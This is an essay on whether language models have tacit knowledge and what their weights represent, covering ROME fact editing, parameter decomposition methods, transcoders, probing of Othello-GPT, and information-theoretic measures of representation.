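In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies gave a more exact account of tacit knowledge, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies to current systems. Davies places tacit knowledge of a rule between two extremes. A system has explicit knowledge of the rule if it contains a statement of the rule and consults it. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs match what the rule would give. Conformity is a weak condition, because a network that correctly sorts cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils.

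For tacit knowledge, Davies sets three conditions:

- Semantic description. The inputs and outputs mean something, as sentences do.
- Causal systematicity. Where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them.
- Syntactic structure. Inputs that belong to the same pattern share a physical property that brings this mechanism into play. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

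Budding gives the example of a network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, one mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and changing that mechanism changes all the answers about the tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers, but changing one of its mechanisms would change only one answer. Researchers therefore have to intervene on the mechanisms to tell the two networks apart.

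Davies denied that networks with distributed representations have tacit knowledge, because he thought they don't meet the third condition. The pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees the same mechanism will process both.

Davies's argument applies only where the code for a thing changes with its context. In the animal network, every proposition about dogs contains the code 11000011, so the weights from those units add the same amounts to the hidden units' totals each time.

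### Do language models meet the conditions?

Budding argues that language models do, under a weaker version of the third condition. She requires only that inputs with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, where embeddings are the vectors into which a model first converts words. This closeness should then lead the model to process the inputs in similar ways.

She concedes too much to Davies in one respect. In most transformers, the embedding layer gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, apart from any code for its position, and only later layers adjust the vector to its context. Repeated words therefore meet even Davies's original condition at the input. A paraphrase that shares no important words with the original, such as "the tallest iron landmark in the French capital", is a harder case.

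Close vectors also aren't enough to show that one mechanism handles all the sentences about the tower. The vectors for "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" may be fairly close because both are famous landmarks, yet questions about them need different answers. Whether the mechanism is shared depends on what the model does with the vectors, so Budding is right to turn to experiments that change the weights.

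### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The experiments concern the block in each transformer layer that computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Budding recounts that Geva and colleagues described these feed-forward blocks in 2021 as key-value memories. Each row of W₁ is a key (distinct from the keys used in attention) that the block compares with the incoming vector h. When h matches a key, the block adds the corresponding column of W₂, the value, to its output. Some keys matched recognisable patterns, such as television series or ranges of time.

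Meng and colleagues used a related idea in 2022 to look for individual facts. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers were important. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", Meng and colleagues intervened at "Tower", the last word of the subject's name.

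They then edited the weights. Let k be the vector that enters W₂ at that point, and let v be the output that would lead the model to answer "Rome". The simplest edit that makes W₂ turn k into v is

W_new = W₂ + (v − W₂k)kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Mathematicians call such a change "rank one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, refines this formula to disturb other common inputs less. The change to the four weights in the animal network was also a rank-one edit.

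The formula shows why an edit can reach beyond the sentence it was made for. For any other vector q that enters the matrix, the output moves by

[(k · q) / (k · k)] (v − W₂k)

Suppose k is (1, 0). A rewording of the question might produce (0.9, 0.3), and its output moves by 90% of the full change. A question about another landmark might produce (0.1, 1), and its output moves by only 10%.

Meng and colleagues found that the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. In one of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin describes a walk to it that passes the Brandenburg Gate. Budding takes the results as preliminary evidence that the edited blocks are common causes of the kind Davies requires, and hence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

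Paraphrases are a limited test, however. The edit depends on a vector that the model computes from the words "Eiffel Tower". A request for a list of sights in Rome starts from a different vector, and the formula gives no reason to expect the tower on that list. A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could both say where it is and include it in the list. The edited weights may therefore hold only a one-way link from the tower to Rome, rather than the fact that the tower is in Rome. Davies's condition is relative to a pattern of meaning, so a model could satisfy it for questions about the tower without satisfying it for all the questions that depend on the fact.

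### Editing a fact without finding it

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits worked about as well in other places as in those that Meng and colleagues' tracing method had picked out. The apparent location of a fact does not predict where editing works. Budding concludes that the tracing method may not reliably find the common cause, and that a fact may be spread over several layers with some redundancy.

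This may happen because each block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a new value written in one layer can outweigh an old value written in another. In the animal network, for example, the ninth input unit was off throughout training, so the usual training method left the weights out of it at their random starting values. Editing these weights was enough to add a fact about fish, even though they had stored nothing about fish before.

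A successful edit thus shows that the edited weights can hold the fact, but not that they held it before the edit. Removal would be a more direct test. If certain weights store the tower's location, deleting their contribution should make the model lose this fact and little else. Redundancy complicates this test, as it does other ablations.

Budding's 2025 paper relies on early models such as GPT-J. She thinks it is reasonable to assume that newer models also have tacit knowledge, since they perform better. But better performance is only indirect evidence, because on her account different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

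### Is a stored fact also a represented one?

Tacit knowledge requires only a component that reliably carries out a rule, so the weights need not represent anything. The gears of Egan's adding machine meet this requirement, since they carry out the rule of addition without representing it. Budding follows Davies in allowing that the common cause may have no content, and she sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word for it.

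The weights that ROME edits are much like gears in this respect. They link an input activation vector that plausibly represents the Eiffel Tower to an output vector that plausibly represents its location. After the edit, the model contains an error, but we can attribute that error to the activation vector that places the tower in Rome. Calling the weights false as well explains nothing more. For facts like this one, the evidence supports the claim that the weights store at least one-way links more than it supports the claim that they represent the facts.

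O'Brien and Opie's templates are a stronger candidate. The match between a unit's fan-in and the average red spectrum explains why the unit responds to red and predicts how strongly it will respond to a new sample. The templates could also be inaccurate. If the instrument that recorded the training samples read too low at long wavelengths, the weights there would be too small, and one could trace the network's later mistakes to those wavelengths.

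## What does taking the weights apart reveal?

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights and identifies which parts matter for which inputs. Editing a fact with ROME requires a researcher to choose the fact and where to write it, but parameter decomposition requires neither choice in advance. Interest in the method grew partly from doubt about whether activations alone can reveal how a network works.

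### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. They argue that anyone who analyses one layer's activity in isolation will probably mistake features of the activations for features of the model.

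Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network treats two input numbers as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve. The curve will also appear in the activations, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network has learned it. The extreme case is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for sparse autoencoder features do not distinguish such a network from a trained one.

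Activity can also fail to show which patterns matter. The red detector's four activation vectors have the same variance, 0.5, in every direction around their average, so principal components analysis does not favour the colour direction (1, 1) over the shape direction (1, −1) or the axis of either unit. Only the output weights, which are both one half, single out (1, 1).

Looking for the sparsest description doesn't solve this problem. When each object has one colour and one shape, the sparsest description uses combined entries such as "red and round". But if three properties of each kind are active at once, the combinations need nine active entries and the separate properties only six. Chughtai and Bushnaq point out that the network might use either arrangement in either case, because nothing forces it to compute with the sparsest one.

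The best reply, from several readers of the post, is that researchers can test a feature by its effects. If changing it alters the output in the expected way, it isn't merely a pattern in the data. One reader added that gradients can find the right direction. In the red detector, the output rises by one half for each unit of h₁ or h₂, so the gradient is (½, ½), which points along (1, 1). Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that anyone who consults the later computation has conceded their point, which was only about studying layers in isolation. They also noted that a direction close but not identical to a feature of the model would pass many tests based on effects.

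Both sides are right, because the argument is about how to find vehicles, not where they are. Activity can vary along the direction (1, 1), even though a researcher needs the output weights to discover that this direction matters. A researcher can accept everything Chughtai and Bushnaq say and still hold that activations are the vehicles.

### Splitting the red detector's weights

The red detector's weights split naturally by column:

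h = (1, 1) × r + (1, −1) × o

The colour part reads redness and writes (1, 1) into the hidden layer. The shape part reads roundness and writes (1, −1). The table shows what each part adds and what the output becomes without it.

| Object | Colour part adds | Shape part adds | Output without colour part | Output without shape part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cube | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Red cube | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
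| White ball | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Red ball | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The network needs the colour part only for red objects. It never needs the shape part, although removing that part changes the hidden layer for both balls. Judging parts by their effect on the final output therefore addresses Chughtai and Bushnaq's complaint, because it excludes a pattern that is prominent in the activations but doesn't affect the output.

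One could also split W by row, with one part for each hidden unit. For the white ball, removing the first unit's part changes the output to −½, and removing the second unit's part changes it to ½. Removing both leaves the correct output of 0, because their contributions cancel. The network therefore needs neither part for white balls if the test only requires that removing both together is harmless, but it needs both if every combination of removals must be harmless. Under the stricter test, adding up the parts needed for each of the four objects gives five for the row split and two for the column split, so the column split is the more compact description.

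Another split is also economical. W is the sum of a part that writes (2, 0) for every red object and a part that writes (−1, 1) × (r − o). The second part never affects the output, because its two numbers cancel there. This split also needs one part for each red object and none for white ones, but its colour part writes only to the first hidden unit. Since (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same effect on the output, even a perfect decomposition of this network would not settle which activity the colour part is responsible for.

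### From attributions to random masks

Nobody knows beforehand how to split a large network's weights into the right parts, so researchers use training to find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, which is a point in "parameter space". They look for parameter components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. They reason that this list contains everything the network learns in training. Knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many units in several layers and still correspond to one component.

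For each batch of inputs, the attribution-based method first uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts them to match the original output. A penalty also favours components that involve few layers and have low rank, which roughly means they read and write along few directions.

The method worked on small artificial networks but was hard to extend. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher must guess how many components an input needs. Gradients are also often poor estimates of what removing a component would do. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, tackled all three problems. They divide each weight matrix into parts of rank one:

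W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each part, called a subcomponent, reads activity along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. In the red detector, the colour part has v = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1). A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

A separately trained function predicts how much the network needs each part for a given input. This causal importance, g, runs from 0 for a part that one can freely remove to 1 for an indispensable one. During training, the method multiplies each part by a mask

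m = g + (1 − g)s

where s is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength up to that. Training requires the output to stay the same under these masks and penalises high importances, so the function has to mark as many parts as possible as removable and be right about them.

For a layer that represents five properties with two units, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the five columns of the weight matrix at almost exactly the right lengths, whereas the older method had shrunk them by about a tenth. The two methods gave different results for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units. Both split the input weights into 100 parts, one per function. The older method also split the output weights into about 100 parts, while the newer one found 50 that the network uses together,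 effectively as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the older result to a badly chosen setting, and their parts match the original computation more closely. But they admit that they hadn't known which answer to expect, so the correct answer may be unclear even for an artificial network.

### Why random masks are not enough

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a small language model. They set four requirements for the parts and gave each requirement its own terms in the training loss.

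| Requirement | Meaning | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The parts add up to the network's weights | L_Δ: the squared size of whatever the parts leave out |
| Minimality | The network needs few parts for any one input | L_importance: the sum of the importances, each raised to a power p |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Any set of parts that includes the needed ones gives nearly the original output | L_stochastic and L_adversarial: the change in output under random and worst-case masks |
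| Simplicity | Each part does as little as possible | L_frequency: an extra penalty on parts that the network needs often |

The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

A counterexample shows why mechanistic faithfulness has to hold for any set of components. For each text in the training data, one could invent a component that gives the original network's output for that text, and declare it necessary for that text only. One last component, never declared necessary, would make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component per text and reproduces every output, but it is a lookup table, and only the last component requires examining the network's weights. The table fails when the components for other texts are also switched on, because they interfere with the right one.

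The strict requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output for one text and another set explains the output for a second text, a network containing both sets should still handle both texts. Without this property, researchers could explain any number of individual outputs and still not explain the network.

Random masks test this only on average and rarely produce the most damaging combinations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without searching for such combinations, they could later find masks that made the outputs worse than random. Their method therefore also searches for damaging masks during training, by repeatedly adjusting s to increase the error, and trains the parts to withstand them.

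A decomposition can't be expected to resist the adversary perfectly. Suppose an input doesn't need 1,000 of the parts, and half of them each add 0.01 to some total while the other half each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel out, but an adversary that removes only the parts that subtract leaves an error of 5. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same s for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to exploit systematic faults rather than accidents of one text.

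Some rank-one parts seemed to do one thing when activity along v was positive and something unrelated when it was negative. The simplicity term discourages such parts through a frequency penalty. A part that the network needs at eight positions in a batch incurs a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, while two parts needed at four positions each together incur 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so splitting the part lowers the penalty. The need for this term shows that polysemantic units can be a problem in the weights too.

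### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues had trained the language model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, they divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each token position, about 2% of those in use.

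The next table shows the model's loss on new text under different masks (lower is better). The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every part with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
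| Every part with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Every part with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 cancels the benefit of almost nine tenths of the training. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder had a similar effect in earlier work. Random masks do better than keeping only the necessary parts, probably because they leave the supposedly unnecessary parts running at about half strength. If so, those parts must still contribute something.

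Worst-case masks are much more damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability could diverge by at most 10.8. Removing only parts marked as unnecessary can therefore make the model's predictions far worse than guessing uniformly.

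Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, as a practical standard, that the parts need to survive only the removals researchers might actually want to make. This is reasonable for someone editing the model. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether the parts are the network's own, because the decomposition does worst on the requirement that was supposed to rule out invented parts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much better resistance to removals is possible, and say they don't know how much is enough.

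The choice of masks also affects the number of parts in an explanation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues selected parts without an adversary, 14 were enough for this prediction, but worst-case masks then destroyed it completely. With an adversary, they needed 162 parts to explain a similar but weaker prediction earlier in the same text.

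Many parts were easy to interpret. In the second layer, one part of the query weights responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one part of the key weights responds to "it". Together they make the model attend from the verb to the pronoun in phrases like "it is". An attention score is a sum of contributions from such pairs, so this is the kind of relation between activation vectors that Mallory describes, traced to the weights that produce it. The parts in this layer's query and key weights usually span several attention heads, which suggests that heads aren't the natural units of attention either.

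### How the parts compare with transcoders

A transcoder is a wide substitute for a feed-forward block, trained to predict the block's output from its input using only a few active entries at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks of their model at once. With the usual training for each method, their decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active items, under all three ways they used to count those items.

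This comparison gives the decomposition an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each block. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders on the final output. Some received activity from the original model, and others received activity that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer's block.

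| Method | Tested on clean activity | Tested on activity with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activity | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| Adversarial decomposition | About 0.32 to 0.42 | About 0.32 to 0.42 |

When the methods are compared on matched terms, the decomposition no longer leads. Transcoders trained on clean activity do better in the setting they were trained for but fail badly in the other. A transcoder that reproduced what a block does should work in both, so these had apparently learned to compensate for conditions during training. Good reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the network's computation, and the decomposition's stability counts in its favour. The decomposition also has an advantage in principle, because any combination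 of its parts is a set of weights that the original network could have had.

The number of parts in use is also stable. By a slightly stricter count, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available ranged from half to four times that of the main run. Transcoders, in contrast, used nearly all their available entries. The parts themselves vary more between training runs. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cite average similarities between best-matching parts from different runs of 0.48 for the write directions and 0.51 for the read directions, where 1 would mean the same direction. One possible reason, suggested by the third split of the red detector, is that different parts can satisfy the same requirements equally well.

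### Rewriting and removing single parts

A decomposition should also let researchers predict the effect of changing a part. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part that activates on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on other colons. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

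Bushnaq and colleagues compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit on both measures. They also say they chose a task that looked favourable. The decomposition helped here mainly by finding the right place to edit, and LoRA benefited from this too, because its training examples were texts on which the chosen part mattered.

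Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a more demanding test with a targeted method, which decomposes only what a network needs for chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one remainder per matrix. They first isolated the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made of these parts alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but diverged by 2 or more on every other language they tried.

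They then studied a 12-layer model that completes the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". Removing the parts of the weights specific to one phrase stopped the model from completing that phrase and left its predictions on other text almost unchanged. This shows that the weights were already supporting the completion, which a successful fact edit does not show.

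Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, leaving the read directions unchanged. The model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", including within ordinary code, and its predictions for most other tokens barely changed. The result is impressive because training had not optimised the parts for swapping, and these were the only two pairs they tried. However, short memorised phrases are an easy case. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that the method may find only some of the mechanisms when a network has several for the same task.

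Without the ordinary text that their method uses alongside the chosen inputs, the parts still reproduced both completions, but removing them damaged much of the model's other behaviour. This matters for an earlier paper that used very little text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) decomposed GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer model, on just two sentences about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Removing one or two of the resulting parts made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on the other facts tested. After the edit for Woods, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. So the removed part held a link from the athlete to the sport but not the reverse, much like the one-way links that ROME writes.

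These experiments strengthen the case that weights store particular associations. They don't yet show that the weights represent facts, because we can describe what each part does without mentioning facts: "when activity points along v, write along u". We add the content when we describe v as activity for "numpy" and u as activity that favours "np".

### Parts defined by the activity they read and write

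Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, build this connection into their method. They argue that a weight matrix has too many possible decompositions for the weights alone to select one, and they use the network's activity to narrow the choice. A sparse list of features must rebuild the activity of the residual stream, as in a sparse autoencoder, and each entry in this list also switches one weight component on or off. If x is the activation vector entering the matrix, the components must together reproduce its output:

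ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Here g is 1 when the corresponding feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ with the matrix's actual output, y = Wx, not the model's final output, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers. This makes the method easier to use on large models.

Under this definition, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in which each component reads its input along the same direction that determines when it is active. Comparing transcoders with weight components then seems to be more about which constraints to impose than about whether to analyse activations or weights.

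Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 68%, 62% and 57% of the time for components from the new method, and 37%, 20% and 22% of the time for components from the adversarial method, which is about chance on the two larger models. On Qwen-3-8B, transcoders scored 60%, slightly above the new method. In that model's matrix, removing selected components found by the new method affected the intended features 6.7 times as precisely as removing random ones, compared with 2.5 times for transcoders and 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

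The new method doesn't require its components to add up to the original weights or survive arbitrary combinations of removals, because Cao and colleagues found that adding such requirements had mixed or harmful effects. The method therefore supports only the weaker claim that a component helps to reproduce what the matrix does, not that it is one of the parts that make up the matrix. The match between features and components is also partly built into the design, since each pair shares an entry in the list. Results from a separately trained autoencoder did confirm, however, that components tend to affect features with similar meanings.

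Chughtai and Bushnaq's worry also applies to the local learning signal. In the red detector, this signal would require the components to reproduce the whole hidden layer, including the shape information that never reaches the output, so the shape part would count as necessary for every ball. The tests of editing precision don't remove the worry, because they also measure effects on activation features. Cao and colleagues went further with GPT-2 small. They decomposed all 72 of its weight matrices and found that removing a pair of query and key components largely suppressed an attention pattern that the model is known to use to choose which name completes a sentence.

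Choosing strictly between weights and activations therefore seems unhelpful for analysis. A weight component reads and writes directions in activation space, and we need the weights to find out which of those directions the network uses. Even the adversarial method calculates causal importance from activations. But weights and activations are still separate candidates for the vehicle of representation.

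Results for larger models are still partial. When Vigouroux and Sharkey wrote, the four-layer model was still the largest with a full decomposition under all four requirements, and their own 12-layer model has only 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies its method to models of up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). The method rewrites weight matrices as units with few incoming and outgoing connections, which yield smaller circuits than trained sparse replacements do at the same accuracy. One version needs only the weights and no data. But Cao and colleagues consider sparse weight decomposition limited in interpretability, so finding a compact circuit in a large model still leaves much unknown about what its parts do.

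Weights alone also cannot determine what the parts are about. A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post noted that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B without knowing what A and B are. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of a small image classifier. Claude correctly found that the output weights divide the ten classes into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the same two groups in their new positions but named the classes as if they were still in the usual order, and all its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong.

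## Is the environment what is represented, or can it be a vehicle too?

Claude misnamed the classes of the reordered image classifier because only the images and labels outside the network determined which output stood for which class. The environment therefore supplies at least part of the content. Shea's method also uses samples from outside a network to find the clusters inside it. A more controversial idea is that a mark, a trail or a written note outside a network could be one of its vehicles.

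### What internal states add to the sensors

Researchers often look for representations by looking for environmental correlates, which are states outside a network that vary with its internal states. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, go further and treat representations as correlations between the environment and the network's activity. They trained simulated agents to find an invisible target in a maze where a pink wall sometimes blocked a shortcut. Agents that encountered the pink wall more often were quicker to develop units that distinguished its presence from its absence. But in the end the distinction was stronger in agents that used the wall to plan their routes, regardless of how often they had encountered it, which suggests that use can strengthen a correlation.

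Sensors are a problem for the view that representations are correlations, since they usually correlate with the environment better than internal states do. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, therefore count only what the internal states add. If E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the state of the remaining units, their measure is equivalent to

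R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains given the sensor readings. The second is the uncertainty that remains given both the sensor readings and the internal states.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be on an agent's left or right, which makes one bit of uncertainty.

| Situation | Uncertainty given the sensors | Uncertainty given sensors and internal state | R |
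|---|---|---|---|
| The object is out of sight and one unit remembers its side | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The object is in view and one unit copies the sensor | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The object is out of sight and the memory is wrong one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A copy of a sensor reading scores zero even if the sensor is faulty, because anyone who knows the reading already knows the copy. A memory can score above zero and still be wrong, as when the object moves after it leaves the agent's view. Marstaller and colleagues welcome this because they think representations must be able to misrepresent.

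They illustrate the zero score with a digital camera, which copies the scene in front of it without learning anything. But suppose the camera keeps yesterday's photograph of a parked car and someone puts the lens cap on. If the car is probably still there, the stored photograph reduces our uncertainty about the street. R is then above zero because the camera has a memory, whether or not anything uses it.

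Requiring a positive R is also too strict as a general test of representation. The red detector's hidden layer is a fixed function of its two inputs, so its R is zero for both colour and shape. R is also zero for any other network whose activity depends only on its present input, including NETtalk, so by this test NETtalk's vowel cluster would represent nothing.

Marstaller and colleagues studied internal models that guide behaviour when the senses don't, using a task that requires them. Simulated agents had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agents' four upward-looking sensors had a gap in the middle, so a single reading often didn't reveal a block's size and could not reveal its direction. The agents' controllers evolved by mutation and selection over 10,000 generations. They were neural networks in one experiment and networks of logic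 gates in another, with 200 runs of each.

Average R rose with performance in both the logic networks and the neural networks. In 18 runs the logic networks came to handle all 80 starting conditions, while the best neural networks handled 77. At the end of the runs, R correlated with performance among the logic networks (0.55) but not significantly among the neural networks (−0.10). These results only weakly support the conclusion that R should predict the success of any cognitive system.

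Part of the difference may come from the measurement. Before calculating R, the researchers rounded each unit's activity in the neural networks to one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below zero. This rounding can only discard information about the environment, so the networks' R may be too low, although the researchers argue that it cannot introduce a bias. They also described the environment with four yes-or-no facts they had chosen, such as whether the block was large. An agent could have kept track of something else without raising R.

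The internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the environment at present. The block's past and present positions are correlated, so an internal state that varies with one will usually vary with the other. A correlation therefore doesn't settle which position the state represents.

### A board that the model never sees

Othello-GPT, which receives only a list of moves, is the best-known case of a network that keeps track of something outside its input. Li and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear probe for each of the board's 64 squares. These probes had an error rate of 26.2% on a randomly initialised model and 1.7% on the trained one, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Li and colleagues also changed the model's moves by editing the board state represented in its activations. Nanda and colleagues later did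 the same in their follow-up, which used linear probes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the nonlinear probes had computed the board themselves. The linear probes largely removed this worry, and later work extended the result to other models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites evidence of linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* retrained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and presents its results as more direct evidence that such models learn the board's layout.

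A probe's score can still be high because the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, corrects for this by comparing each score with a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is 1. For the floor, Garg used a method that records which player placed each disc but ignores later flips, and it was right about 80% of the time. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty reached 74%, so its share recovered is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.3. With "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white, the floor was 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which recovers more than nine tenths of the gap. The model therefore computes which discs have been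 flipped.

The same correction undermines some other well-known results. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that the language model Llama 2 represents the coordinates of named places. A baseline using only short runs of letters from the names explained 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, although the published probes still recovered 63% to 77% of what was left. Within New York City, where place names often contain a borough name or street number, the letters explained 33%. The probes explained 22% for the smaller Llama 2 model and 36% for the larger, so these scores don't show that either model has a map of the city.

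Garg tests what a model computes rather than what it uses, but the floor solves a problem with applying Marstaller and colleagues' measure, R, to language models. The value of R depends on what counts as the sensor reading. Othello-GPT's R is zero if the reading is the whole list of moves, because the list already determines the board, but well above zero if the reading is only the latest move. Either choice is defensible, since attention lets a transformer draw on the whole list at once. A floor avoids the choice by comparing the network with a simpler way of using the same input.

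In 2024, Shai and colleagues found a stranger correlate after training small transformers on sequences of symbols from processes with hidden states. A simple process of this kind could be a machine that is in state A or state B. At each step it prints the letter of its state 80% of the time and the other letter 20% of the time, then has a 10% chance of switching state. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an "A" should think state A 80% likely. Allowing for a possible switch reduces this to 74%, and a second "A" raises it to 92%.

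With three hidden states, the observer's probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the transformer's residual stream that reproduced this fractal. In another process, some histories lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions further ahead. The researchers could tell these histories apart from the transformer's activity when they combined several layers.

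A linear map of this kind is a probe, so it doesn't show that later layers use the probabilities. It is also unclear what the activity would represent. The machine is in either state A or state B, and the 92% describes an observer's evidence about which. The activity might represent the hidden state with a certain confidence, or a summary of the symbols so far. We can't tell which from the correlation, because the symbols determine the probabilities.

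### Is a language model's state about text or about the world?

Language models raise the same question on a larger scale, because many of them have only received text. Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. But it has never come across a coconut, so it seems unable to represent coconuts, even when it sends messages about them.

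Those who disagree often point to structural correspondences. For example, several language models produce activation vectors for colour words that are arranged somewhat like the colours. Williams points out that this could be a side effect of learning how words are used. People use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that had learned only the statistics of the words would show much the same arrangement.

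He argues that a correspondence gives a model contents about the world only if the model exploits it, which requires two things. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the vehicles. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of this when they extracted the vector that a model adds to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to activity for "China" tended to produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

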